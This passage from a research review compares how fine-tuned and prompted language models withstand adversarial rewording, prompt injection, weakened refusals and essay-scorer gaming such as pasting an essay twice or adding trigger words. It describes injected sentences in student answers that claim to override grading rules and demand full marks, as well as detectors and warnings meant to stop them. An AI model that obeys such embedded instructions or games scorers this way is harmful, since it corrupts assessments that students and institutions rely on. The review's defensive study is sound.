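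The low clean accuracy on news topics may be partly due to the researchers asking the models for up to 20 guesses per text. Accuracy was also low on their third task, yes-or-no questions that need some reasoning. Llama-3 answered only 60.2% correctly, with an ASR of 45.7%. A model that knew 20% of the answers and guessed the rest would also get 60% right. Two-thirds of its correct answers would be lucky guesses, which a small edit could easily change.

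Some of the successful edits may also have changed the meaning of the text. In one review, "a refreshingly serious look at young women" became "a blithely serious heed at young women", and Llama-3 changed its label from positive to negative. The edit removed "refreshingly", which conveyed most of the praise, so some human readers might have changed their minds too.

*From Insight to Exploit* tested larger prompted models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, on spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false political claims. An earlier attack, which used a language model to make simple edits, had success rates between 0% and 1.2%, so testing with it alone would have made these classifiers seem almost immune. The paper's two new attacks have language models rewrite the text and revise it after each failure. Their success rates were between 25% and 97% for GPT-4o and between 60% and 100% for Llama-3-70B.

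Rewriting a whole text can change the right answer more easily than swapping a few words can. A false claim can become true when it is softened, and a hateful message can stop being hateful. During the attack, a language model judged whether each rewrite was close enough to the original. The researchers read the spam messages rewritten by the simpler of their attacks on Llama-3-70B and found that many were much shorter and kept only fragments of the original, though Llama had rated them as very similar. The highest attack success rates therefore probably overstate how often the models were wrong.

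### Why a large prompted model and a small fine-tuned one are hard to compare

The attack success rate on short film reviews was 86.6% against fine-tuned BERT in Jin and colleagues' study, and 19.7% against prompted Llama-3 in Formento and colleagues'. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the two models also differ in size, pretraining and instruction training, and they faced different attacks. Any of these differences could produce a large gap.

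Model size alone can substantially affect how easily a model is fooled. Nookala and colleagues trained four sizes of ALBERT with LM-BFF on the same number of sentiment examples. The smallest model's accuracy was 34.2% on AdvGLUE and 85.6% on clean examples, while the largest model's was 54.1% and 94.0%.

Pretraining can have an even larger effect. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large are similar in design and size but were pretrained differently. When fine-tuned with the same method, BERT-large got 29.9% of the adversarial sentiment texts right and RoBERTa-large got 58.8%. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* compared T5 with 3 billion weights and OPT with 2.7 billion, both fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The ASR was 84.4% for T5 and 11.0% for OPT, a wider gap than the one between BERT and Llama-3. The order reversed when the models sorted encyclopedia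 entries by topic, with an ASR of 13.2% for T5 and 23.5% for OPT.

Most large prompted models have also been fine-tuned to follow instructions, and this training made Flan-T5 easier to fool than T5 at most sizes. A prompted chat model is therefore a poor substitute for a model with no fine-tuning.

The attacks also differ. Unlike the attack on Llama-3, TextFooler had confidence scores to guide it and no five-word limit. An attack designed for small classifiers may also do badly against a large prompted model because the attack lacks the information it needs. That result would be weak evidence of how the model would fare against an attack designed for such models.

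### Prompt injection can reverse the comparison

A model that resists injected instructions can still be fooled by altered wording. *From Insight to Exploit* also tried an existing prompt-injection attack on both of its models. The attack succeeded on 38% to 100% of texts with Llama-3-70B, depending on the dataset, but on at most 5.8% with GPT-4o. The paper attributes the difference to OpenAI training GPT-4o to prioritize a developer's instructions over text from users. Despite this training, the rewriting attacks still often fooled GPT-4o.

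Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023), in *Jatmo*, proposed avoiding the problem by fine-tuning. A prompted model receives the developer's instruction P and the untrusted text D together, and its instruction training may lead it to obey commands in either. Jatmo instead produces a separate model for each task, in three steps:

1. The developer collects example inputs D for the task, or has GPT-4 invent them.
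2. A teacher model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, receives P + D for each example and produces an output R. The examples contain no attacks, so the teacher's own weakness to injection does no harm here.
3. The developer fine-tunes a base model, one with no instruction training, to produce R from D alone.

The fine-tuned model works without instructions because its training fixes its task. It also hasn't been trained to follow instructions, so it should treat an injected instruction as more text to process.

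Piet and colleagues fine-tuned davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, for seven tasks, with at most 400 training examples each. The output quality of the resulting Jatmo models was within 2% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's. On average, the best injections worked 87% of the time against prompted GPT-3.5-Turbo and less than 0.5% of the time against the Jatmo models. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, they succeeded on 89% to 100% of texts in sentiment analysis and 84% to 89% in toxic comment detection, depending on the injection's position in the text. They never succeeded against the Jatmo models for those two tasks.

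The comparison favours Jatmo in two ways. It uses two different models, and the researchers took 10 of the 13 injections for each task from a public collection, picking those that worked best against GPT-3.5-Turbo. Injections chosen for their success against davinci-002 might have succeeded more often.

The test also counted an injection as successful only if the model's whole output was a particular word chosen by the attacker. Someone attacking a sentiment classifier would more likely want to change its output from "negative" to "positive", which the test would have recorded as a failed attack. The zeros for classification therefore show that attackers could not replace the output with their chosen word, but not whether they could change the label. Piet and colleagues say they did not design Jatmo to stop ordinary adversarial examples.

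### A later test of Jatmo

Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested the approach with an automated search for effective injections. They fine-tuned three base models with LoRA to summarise product reviews, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on the same 1,500 examples. They tested each model with 72 injections meant to make it add a word to its summary and 72 meant to make it give the current date.

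| Model | Instruction training | Injections that succeeded | Overlap with reference summaries (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion weights | No | 9.7% | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion weights | No | 11.1% | 0.33 |
| Qwen1.5, 4 billion weights | No | 25.0% | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Yes | 100% | 0.88 |

The GPT-3.5-Turbo result is the most useful because Piet and colleagues had no fine-tuned version of that model. Training it for a single task gave it no protection, as they had predicted for models that already follow instructions. Jatmo's resistance therefore seems to come mainly from the base model's lack of instruction training, and less from fine-tuning itself. Comparing the base and chat versions of LLaMA-2 after fine-tuning both on the same examples would test this better, since GPT-3.5-Turbo also differs from the other models in size and pretraining.

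The base models did much worse here than in the original study, but part of the difference comes from the scoring. Suri and McCrae counted an attack as successful if the chosen word came at the end of an otherwise normal summary, while Piet and colleagues would have counted that as a failed attack. Suri and McCrae also searched for injections more systematically. Even so, 10% to 25% of attacks succeeded, so base models are not immune. Suri and McCrae suggest that pretraining on tutorials and other instructional pages gives these models some tendency to follow commands.

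Suri and McCrae also argue that models which write better summaries are easier to hijack. The order of the four models fits this claim but is weak evidence for a trade-off. GPT-3.5 wrote the reference summaries, so GPT-3.5-Turbo had an advantage on the overlap score. Without that model only three remain, and the gap between the smaller Qwen and LLaMA-2 is two successful injections out of 144.

Jatmo also requires a new model for every task. Other methods fine-tune a general-purpose model to resist injection while still following its user's instructions. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested two of them, StruQ and SecAlign, and found that the models became substantially less useful for general tasks. Existing injections still worked on these models, and attacks adapted to the defence worked better. Jatmo's restriction to one task is less of a problem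 for a classifier, which has only one task, than for a chatbot.

### Weakened refusals are a different loss

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even when the new training data are harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported that ordinary instruction data weakened the safeguards of Llama-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, though less than harmful data did. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) looked for features of the fine-tuning data, such as its wording and toxicity, that might explain why some datasets weaken safeguards more than others.

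Studies of refusals also report an "attack success rate", but they use the term for the share of harmful requests that the model answers. A high rate in this sense does not imply a high rate in the sense used for classifiers. For example, fine-tuning a chat model to detect spam could make it harder to fool with reworded spam but more willing to answer a harmful question.

The comparison model also differs between studies. The original chat model already refuses harmful requests, so researchers can measure how much of that behaviour fine-tuning removes. They can't do this with BERT or a base model like the one Jatmo uses, because neither is trained to refuse. In practice, weakened refusals matter little if the model only outputs labels through a classification head, but they matter a great deal if it also writes replies to users.

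## Stress tests of fine-tuned essay scorers

A student can try to get a higher score from an automated essay scorer by padding the essay or pasting it in twice. Researchers have tested tricks like these on several fine-tuned scorers, and some work very well. Most of the tests include no untuned model for comparison, so they show that an accurate scorer can be fooled but not whether fine-tuning made it easier to fool.

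### From an essay to a score

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) built a typical fine-tuned scorer at ETS, which makes the GRE and TOEFL exams. They started from DeBERTa-v3-base, a pretrained model related to BERT, and added a small two-layer head that outputs a single score between 1 and 6. They then trained the head and DeBERTa together to reduce the squared difference between this score and the human one.

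In *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models*, Ormerod and Kehat (2025) gave most of their models a classification head with one output for each possible score. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to write the score as text.

Researchers usually judge a scorer by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which measures how well its scores agree with human ones:

QWK = 1 − D / C

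D is the average squared difference between the machine's score and the human's. C is what that average would be if the machine's scores were randomly reassigned among the essays. A perfect scorer gets 1, and one that does no better than chance gets 0. Because the differences are squared, a two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error.

If the human and machine scores have the same average and a standard deviation of one point, C is 2. If the machine also matches the human on 74% of essays and is one point off on the other 26%, D is 0.26 and QWK is 0.87.

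If one student in a hundred cheats and gains a point by it, D rises to about 0.27 and QWK falls to about 0.865. A scorer could therefore reward every cheat in its test set and still look almost as accurate as before. Real test sets probably contain few cheats, if any.

### How much accuracy does fine-tuning add?

*Exploring zero-shot essay scoring* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompted and fine-tuned scorers on the same essays. The prompted scorer was Llama-3.1-8B, used in two ways. In direct scoring, the model read a rubric and gave the essay a score from 1 to 5. In pairwise scoring, it compared the essay with 16 others, and the essay's score was the share of comparisons it won. The fine-tuned models trained on about 10,000 human-scored essays from TOEFL11, written by non-native speakers, or about 4,000 from Ellipse, written by school students learning English.

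| Scorer | QWK on TOEFL11 | QWK on Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct scoring | 0.395 | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise scoring | 0.574 | 0.526 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.728 | 0.605 |
| DualBERT, fine-tuned | 0.722 | 0.717 |

On TOEFL11, fine-tuned BERT's QWK was 0.33 higher than direct scoring's and 0.15 higher than pairwise scoring's. The gain from fine-tuning therefore depends heavily on how well researchers prompt the other model. Adding scored example essays to the prompt also narrows the gap. Five examples raised direct scoring's QWK on TOEFL11 to 0.579. On a third set of essays, ASAP++, 20 examples raised it from 0.252 to 0.661, compared with 0.755 for the best fine-tuned model.

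The two scorers use different models, BERT and Llama, so these figures do not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B is also small and old by current standards, and a newer prompted model might do better.

Some of the gain from fine-tuning doesn't require human scores. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned DualBERT on Llama's highest-confidence pairwise judgements, and it reached 0.681 on TOEFL11, compared with 0.574 for Llama itself.

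Fine-tuned scorers can also agree with human scores more closely than two human markers agree with each other. Ormerod and Kehat fine-tuned six models on ASAP 2.0, a large set of school essays, and their QWKs ranged from 0.784 to 0.798, compared with 0.745 for two human raters. Llama, with 8 billion weights, did no better (0.792) than Longformer, with 149 million (0.798). A developer could easily conclude from these results that such a scorer is ready to replace a human marker.

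### Pasting an essay in twice

Ravindran and Choi tested whether that kind of accuracy protects a scorer against cheating. They used Persuade 2.0, about 25,000 argumentative essays by students in grades 6 to 12, which human raters had scored from 1 to 6. They fine-tuned DeBERTa on 15,528 essays and tested it on another 10,356, where its QWK was 0.87. Then they altered every test essay in seven ways and recorded how the model's score changed.

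| Change to the essay | Average change, all essays | Average change, essays that humans scored 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole essay pasted in twice | +0.93 | +0.99 |
| Whole essay pasted in three times | +1.28 | +1.49 |
| Ten words typical of high-scoring essays added | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Words typical of low-scoring essays added | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Short paragraph of empty, fancy prose added | −0.05 | −0.08 |
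| Blocks of text put in a new order | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| All words put in a random order | −2.10 | −1.86 |

If an essay that a human scored 3 also got 3.0 from the model, adding ten impressive words at the end would lower the model's score to about 2.9, which still rounds to 3. Pasting the essay in twice, which adds no ideas, would raise the score to about 4.0. Pasting it in three times would raise it to 4.49, just short of rounding up to 5. The gain varies from essay to essay, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so roughly half of such tripled essays would reach 5. (The paper's text gives the average gain for a tripled essay at this level as 1.42, but its table gives that figure for essays scored 2.)

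Nearly 80% of doubled essays gained at least one point after rounding, and about 10% gained two. Of the tripled essays, about half gained one point and 40% gained two. Very few lost points. The best essays, which humans had scored 6, had little to gain. They rose by 0.27 when doubled and by 0.01 when tripled.

Giving a doubled essay a higher score is clearly a mistake. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 200 people about altered essays. When an essay repeated some of its own sentences, 72% of raters lowered its score and only 14% raised it.

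Ravindran and Choi point out that a simple program could detect exact copies. It would not stop a student from adding length in other ways, such as restating each point in different words, and they did not test these.

The small effects in the table don't show that DeBERTa ignores empty prose, because the test may have added too little of it to matter. The fancy paragraph has only 26 words, while doubling a typical essay adds several hundred. A full page of empty prose might raise the score.

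The reordering test is also mild, because it moved only blocks of text separated by line breaks. Most sentences probably kept their neighbours, and an essay typed as a single block did not change at all. The result suggests that the order of paragraphs has little effect on the model's scores, but it does not show that the same is true of thoroughly shuffled sentences.

### Why scorers learn to reward length

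Human markers tend to give longer essays higher scores, often for good reason, since a student with more to say usually writes more. Liu, Xu and Zhu (2019) noticed in *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning* that the lowest-scoring essays in ASAP, the older set of school essays on which ASAP++ is based, were usually very short. A model can therefore reduce its training error by scoring longer essays higher, whether or not it also learns to judge the argument.

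Ordinary testing does not expose this, because developers take the test essays from the same collection as the training essays. If the students who argue well also write more, a scorer that judges arguments and one that mostly counts words will give similar scores and have similar QWKs. Their scores diverge only on essays whose length doesn't match their quality, such as a mediocre essay pasted in twice, and a normal test set has few of those.

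A formula with no training shows how far a scorer can get on simple clues. Choi and colleagues multiplied two quantities:

log(1 + number of words) × log(1 + number of different words)

They then adjusted the result for grammar. The formula reached a QWK of 0.575 on TOEFL11, 0.558 on ASAP++ and 0.492 on Ellipse, better than Llama's direct scoring on all three. It would also reward duplication. Doubling a TOEFL11 essay of average length (348 words) raises the first logarithm from 5.86 to 6.55. The number of different words and the grammar score, which is an average over sentences, stay the same, so the product rises by 12%.

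DeBERTa does more than count words, since it scored essays 2.10 points lower on average when their words were put in random order, which left length and vocabulary unchanged. The model seems to reward length in text that otherwise reads like normal writing, and a duplicated essay is longer and still reads that way.

Automated scorers rewarded length long before language models were fine-tuned for the task. Earlier scorers combined features that their developers chose by hand, and length was commonly one of them. EASE, an open-source scorer of this kind, gave higher scores to about 80% of the altered essays that Kabra and colleagues tried on it, the worst result among their five scorers. People would have marked down most of those essays. Language models fine-tuned on human scores learn the length shortcut too, but so, probably, will any method that learns from the same scores.

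Kabra and colleagues also tested the effect of length separately from that of the added material. They inserted text from elsewhere into essays, sometimes letting the essay grow and sometimes keeping its length fixed. The share of essays whose scores rose was larger when the essay could grow than when its length was fixed, by 12% for text inserted at the start and 7% for text inserted at the end. Length made no difference for text inserted in the middle. These averages over five older scorers suggest a weaker length effect than in DeBERTa, but the insertions were also much smaller, at most a quarter of the essay.

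### Can developers remove the shortcut?

Deleting the word count from a feature-based scorer may reduce its accuracy without making it harder to game. Silveira, Barbosa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Investigating Universal Adversarial Attacks Against Transformers-Based Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* that text features tend to rise and fall together. A scorer without a word count can still give longer essays higher scores through vocabulary size or the number of clauses.

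A scorer that ignores essay length could be considerably less accurate. Liu and colleagues combined a neural network with handcrafted features, including essay length, vocabulary size and grammatical errors. The network alone had an average QWK of 0.730 and the features alone 0.718, but together they reached 0.773. Length was only one of several features, so its own contribution may be smaller.

A neural scorer has no separate word-count feature to remove, because it infers length from the text. *Countering the influence of essay length in neural essay scoring* (Jeon and Strube, 2021) addresses this problem, and Ravindran and Choi cite it as evidence that length still has too much influence on such scorers. Ravindran and Choi suggest correcting scores for length or training on altered essays, but they tried neither on DeBERTa.

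Any correction also has to leave some of the effect of length on scores in place. A student who develops three arguments instead of one will write a longer essay and deserves credit for the extra material. The correction should remove only the reward for length that adds nothing, which a fixed penalty per word cannot do.

### Ignoring damage and overreacting to a few words

Kabra and colleagues looked for weaknesses beyond the one that duplication exploits. They altered 2,600 ASAP essays in 15 ways, which included adding song lyrics, deleting the conclusion and introducing grammatical mistakes. They argue that QWK can't show which qualities a scorer measures, or whether it reacts too little or too much when those qualities change. Many of the scorers reacted too little, and their scores often stayed nearly the same or went up after changes of up to 25% of the text.

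The researchers also submitted text from BABEL, a program that strings obscure words into grammatical nonsense. A scorer using BERT gave it an average of 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 6 on one question and 53 out of 60 on another. An older network that did not use BERT gave averages of 2.5 and 33.9 on the same questions.

The scorer that gave BABEL essays high marks was the combined system from Liu and colleagues, which uses pretrained BERT only to turn each sentence into numbers and then adds the handcrafted features. BABEL essays are long and have a rich vocabulary, so their high marks may have come from those features rather than from BERT. Liu and colleagues designed the system partly to catch shuffled and off-topic essays, but that did not enable it to catch fluent nonsense.

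Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, studied why scorers behave like this. An overstable scorer barely reacts to large changes in an essay, and an oversensitive one reacts strongly to tiny changes. They tested three scorers on ASAP, including one that puts a single trained layer on top of BERT and has a QWK of 0.74.

To test for overstability, they deleted the words they estimated contributed least to the score. With a quarter of the words gone, the BERT scorer kept 95% of its original QWK, although the remaining text was often ungrammatical. Shuffling the sentences changed its scores by about 3%, and the paper reports similar results for shuffling the words. Two expert raters who looked at samples of the altered essays often could not understand the text, and they agreed that the scores should have dropped.

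The researchers conclude that these scorers treat an essay as a bag of words, responding to which words appear but not to their order. That isn't true of the DeBERTa scorer, which took off more than two points when the words were out of order. One possible reason is that Ravindran and Choi fine-tuned the whole model, while the BERT scorer's main version seems to have used BERT's pretrained features unchanged. If that is the reason, fine-tuning made the scorer harder to fool with shuffled words. But the two studies also used different models and essays, which might explain the difference instead.

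To test for oversensitivity, Singla and colleagues searched for triggers, short strings of words that raise the score of almost any essay. The search starts with "the the the" and uses the model's gradients to replace each word with one that raises scores further. Finding a trigger requires access to the model, but anyone can then paste it into an essay. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised the scores of all essays on one question, by half the scale on average, though the scorer was an older network.

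BERT was less vulnerable. Three-word triggers raised its scores on 46% to 89% of essays, depending on the question, and 20-word triggers raised them on 61% to 95%. These percentages include increases of any size. Many triggers contained words that appeared in only a few training essays. Those essays mostly had the same score, so the model had learned to associate the word with that score.

The ten impressive words that failed to fool DeBERTa, such as "theatre" and "extracurriculars", were roughly what a student could guess. Ravindran and Choi picked them because they were much more common in essays scored 4 to 6 than in essays scored 1 to 3. A search against DeBERTa itself might still find three words that fool it. With film reviews, TextFooler did far more damage when it chose its words by querying the model than when it swapped words at random.

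### Fake essays that a student could write

Silveira and colleagues assumed that attackers see only the final score and don't know what kind of model produced it. To imitate what students might learn by sharing results, they trained a simple linear scorer on 72 text features and found that adverbs and adjectives were among those it weighted most. They then wrote ten fake essays, some just lists of adverbs or adjectives and others a single sentence repeated many times.

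They submitted these to four scorers for the essay in Brazil's national university entrance exam, which is marked out of 1,000 points. The scorers were the linear scorer; BERT, fine-tuned on Portuguese essays; Phi-3, a 14-billion-weight Microsoft model that they fine-tuned with LoRA; and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which they only prompted. They counted a score of 600 or more as a success for the attacker because Brazilian schools usually require 6 or 7 out of 10 to pass. The table shows three of the ten results, but the averages and counts cover all ten.

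| Fake essay | Linear scorer | BERT, fine-tuned | Phi-3, fine-tuned | Gemini, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One list of adjectives | 800 | 360 | 240 | 640 |
| The same list in four paragraphs | 800 | 440 | 440 | 400 |
| A stock conclusion in seven identical paragraphs | 800 | 800 | 560 | 160 |
| Average of all ten | 852 | 524 | 308 | 316 |
| Fake essays with 600 or more | 10 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

BERT gave more points as the text got longer, much as DeBERTa did. It gave the seven identical paragraphs 800, which the paper describes as its highest score in practice. Gemini's score instead fell from 440 points for one copy of the stock conclusion to 160 for seven, so it apparently detected the repetition. But Gemini also gave a passing score to a bare list of 12 adjectives, which neither fine-tuned model did.

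The paper concludes that Phi-3 was easier to fool than Gemini on the stock conclusion, and that this fits earlier findings that fine-tuning improves performance but reduces robustness. Its full results don't support a general trade-off between the two. Across the ten fake essays, Phi-3 and Gemini gave almost the same average score, and only Gemini gave any of them a passing score. Phi-3 agreed better with human markers than Gemini on three of the exam's five criteria, so on this small test the more accurate model was no easier to fool overall.

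Ten fake essays are too few to rank the scorers, and the models differ in much more than fine-tuning. Gemini is probably far larger than Phi-3, and the researchers used a basic prompt. The study does suggest that each kind of scorer has its own weakness.

The earlier finding that Silveira and colleagues cite comes from *A Comparative Study of Pretrained Language Models for Automated Essay Scoring* (2020), in which Wangkriangkri and colleagues built scorers on GloVe, ELMo and BERT. GloVe gives each word a fixed list of numbers, while ELMo and BERT also take the surrounding words into account. The models differ in design and pretraining as well as fine-tuning, so comparing them can't show which difference made a scorer easier to fool.

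Automated short-answer graders have similar weaknesses, and *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) tests training methods meant to reduce them.

### The comparison that is missing

Like BERT, DeBERTa gives no scores before fine-tuning. Ravindran and Choi could instead have frozen its pretrained weights, trained only the head on the same 15,528 essays, and doubled the same test essays. If the frozen version's scores rose by much less than 0.93 points, the weakness would probably come from changing the pretrained weights. If they rose by about as much, it would more likely come from the human scores that both versions learned from.

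Singla and colleagues tried both fine-tuning BERT and using its pretrained features, and found no statistically significant difference in results. They did not report how the two versions responded to triggers or shuffled text, so the comparison doesn't show whether fine-tuning made the scorer easier to fool.

A test comparing fine-tuned and frozen versions of a scorer would need to report each version's accuracy (QWK) as well as the change in score. A less accurate frozen version might be harder to fool simply because it responds less to everything in the essay, including the quality of the writing.

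## Stress tests of prompted graders, and the comparison with fine-tuned ones

Pasting an essay in twice raised the fine-tuned DeBERTa scorer's marks by 0.93 points on average. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, ran the same test on a scorer built around prompted GPT-5-series models, and its marks fell slightly. But prompted graders have a different weakness, because they often follow instructions that a student writes into the answer.

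### A scorer that is partly prompted and partly trained

Both authors work for Acuity Insights, which built the scorer and runs the test it marks. Students are given a description of an awkward situation and explain how they would handle it. In one example, two friends leading a group project disagree about a strict schedule, and the student has to explain how they could have planned better with the group. Students earn marks for skills such as collaboration and critical thinking, not for the quality of their writing.

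The scorer first uses GPT-5-series models to judge which features a response shows, such as a sensible way to resolve the conflict. It then uses a regression, here a formula that gives each feature a weight, to turn those judgements into a score from 1 to 5. The developers fitted and checked the regression on 26,571 responses that human raters had already scored.

For the stress tests, Walsh and Ivan chose 545 responses covering all 30 questions and the whole range of scores. The table gives the main results. Cohen's d is the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

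| Change to the response | Average score | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – |
| Response pasted in twice | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Sentence added that names the skill being tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Summary of the situation added | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Stock sentence about being respectful added | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| 30% of characters altered | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| 40% of characters altered | 2.24 | −0.70 |
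| Response to another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Response to a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Adding a summary of the situation made responses 77% longer but barely changed the average score. This also suggests that the drop after duplication was real, because random variation from rescoring the responses would have shifted the other averages too.

Adding the stock sentence raised scores a little on average, but it may have done more for weak responses than for strong ones. That would explain why the standard deviation of the scores fell from 1.17 to 1.02. Walsh and Ivan tested only one such sentence and say that others, or several together, need more study.

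Misspellings barely affected the scores until about a third of the characters had changed. The researchers inserted, deleted and replaced letters at random, which makes a text harder to read than ordinary typing mistakes do. Ignoring spelling is right for this test, but it would be a fault in a scorer for a language exam.

Simpler wording lowered scores a bit more than Walsh and Ivan suggest. GPT-5 mini rewrote the responses at different reading levels, and they report very small or negligible differences between versions up to about six school grades apart. Across the full range they tested, the average score rose by 0.33 points, from 2.89 for the simplest versions to 3.22 for the most complex, which is slightly more than the loss from duplication. The simplest versions were also shorter, at 42 words compared with 49, so some of them may have lost content.

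Scores fell the most for off-topic responses. When the researchers paired responses with questions about a different skill, 35% got the lowest possible score, up from 3.7%, but the other 65% still scored above the minimum.

### Why these results don't isolate fine-tuning

The prompted and fine-tuned scorers were tested on very different texts, so their results don't show that prompted models resist duplication better than fine-tuned ones. The responses in Walsh and Ivan's study average 54 words, so duplicating one adds only about 53, and the repetition is obvious. Duplicating a typical essay in the DeBERTa study added several hundred words.

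Length may also have affected the two sets of human ratings differently. Acuity's raters were judging personal and professional skills, not essays, so a model trained on their ratings may have been less likely to learn length as a shortcut.

Acuity's scorer is also only partly prompted. Its regression learned from human ratings, as DeBERTa did, but it could learn only how much weight to give each feature. If no feature measures length, the regression can't reward length directly, even if length predicts the human ratings well. DeBERTa can use anything in the text. The developers' choice of features may protect the scorer more than prompting does.

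Fine-tuning DeBERTa on Acuity's responses and then duplicating the same 545 responses would remove the differences in length, subject and raters. If DeBERTa's scores still rose, the cause would more likely be the way it learns from the ratings.

### Padding when the grader has a reference answer

Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tested prompted graders with no training on the task. Each grader received a question, a correct reference answer and a response, and judged whether the response matched the reference. Two language models, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B, wrote the responses to more than 3,500 questions from two difficult exam sets, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond.

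The researchers told these models to try three tricks: write at length, give several vague answers when unsure, or state the correct answer first and contradict it later. They report that all three tricks lowered average scores, except with the smallest grader, Gemma-2-2B, on GPQA Diamond.

Giving several vague answers succeeded more often when the grader could give partial credit. When the grader could answer only "correct" or "incorrect", it turned a failing response into a passing one for at most 9.4% of GPQA questions. With partial credit, it raised the score on 13% to 49% of questions. Part of this difference comes from the definition of success, since any increase counted under partial credit, even one of 0.1.

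The paper's table also contains exceptions to the main finding. With partial credit, vague answers from Qwen2.5-7B scored higher on average than its ordinary answers in seven of eight comparisons. The effects were small, with Cohen's d no higher than 0.22, but they suggest that a weaker student may gain from hedging.

This is only indirect evidence about padding an essay. The models wrote new answers for each trick, so a longer answer may have been worse and deserved its lower score. A reference answer also gives the grader something definite to look for, whereas an essay scorer usually has only a rubric.

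### Instructions hidden in an essay

A grader that ignores padding may still follow an instruction addressed to it in the essay. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues tested this in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), using essays from a trial of Estonia's national exams. They prompted GPT-4.1 with the official rubric and had it score each essay from 0 to 3 on nine criteria, for a maximum of 27 points.

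They then took 100 essays by ninth-grade students and added a final sentence to each that claimed to override the grading instructions and demanded the highest mark. Every essay's score rose by at least 2 points. The average gain was 6.43 points, and the largest was 16.

The paper describes most of these gains as small, but 6.43 points is more than twice GPT-4.1's average error against human markers on ninth-grade essays (2.94 points). GPT-4.1 normally gave these essays about 17.8 points, which left about 9.2 to gain. If the 100 essays were typical, one sentence raised the score by about 70% of the points still available.

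Karjus and colleagues say that this was not a systematic test. They tried one sentence on one model, and their prompt did not warn about instructions in the essay. They also trained statistical scorers on human marks for five of the nine criteria. These scorers use measurements such as the number of spelling corrections and cannot follow instructions. The researchers do not report running the altered essays through them, which would have been a useful comparison.

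### Five graders and three kinds of injection

In a larger study, *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) collected 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science. Five prompted models graded the answers using a rubric, first as written and then with added text.

The researchers assumed that a student doesn't know the question in advance, can't see the rubric and doesn't know which model is grading. The added text therefore had to work on any question. They tried three approaches:

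- **Hand-written instructions** told the grader to ignore the rubric and award full marks, or tried to replace the question or the grader's role.
- **Machine-refined instructions** came from a second language model, which wrote an instruction, saw how much it raised scores on practice answers, and tried to improve it.
- **False examples** consisted of 32 student answers, each with a made-up full score and a justification, placed before the student's own answer.

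On average, the added text raised the score of 56.9% of answers. Llama-3.1-8B was the easiest to manipulate. Hand-written instructions raised every score it gave, by an average of 40% to 83% of the scale, depending on the question set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant. Either kind of instruction raised fewer than 10% of its scores, but false examples raised them much more often.

The 56.9% counts any increase in score, however small. A grader whose scores vary slightly between runs would therefore show some "successful attacks" even on unchanged answers. This may explain the few successes of direct instructions against Claude, whose average scores hardly rose and sometimes fell, but it can't explain the Llama results.

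Machine-refined instructions worked less well than hand-written ones. The second model was given only the change in scores, with no explanation of why an attempt had failed. False examples worked best overall, but they are the hardest to use in an exam because a student would have to paste in 32 graded answers. A length limit would stop many such attempts, and a human marker would notice them at once.

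### Warnings and detectors

Li, Filippov and colleagues tested two defences that leave the grader's weights unchanged. One adds a warning to the grading prompt, and the other uses a separate model, PIGuard, to detect suspicious answers before grading. The table shows the share of answers whose scores still rose.

| Grader | Hand-written instructions, with warning | Hand-written instructions, with detector | False examples, with warning | False examples, with detector |
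|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54.0% | 6.3% | 72.8% | 14.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.3% | 22.2% | 56.3% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 40.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2% | 4.1% | 84.4% | 16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.9% | 7.0% | 72.7% | 18.2% |

The warning is simple to add and changed the scores of ordinary answers by less than 1%, but most graders remained easy to manipulate. The warning's position in the prompt may matter. In one analysis of Qwen3-4B, a warning placed before the student's answer reduced the model's attention to the injected text (how much the model draws on that text) by 54.5%. Two warnings placed after the answer reduced it by about 28% and 32%. The warnings also differed in wording, so position may not fully explain the difference.

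The detector did much better, partly because the researchers assumed that every answer it caught would then be scored correctly. In practice, someone would have to remove the injected text or mark the answer by hand. A second detector caught 95.8% of answers with hand-written instructions but only 3.3% of those with false examples, so how well a detector does on familiar attacks is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones.

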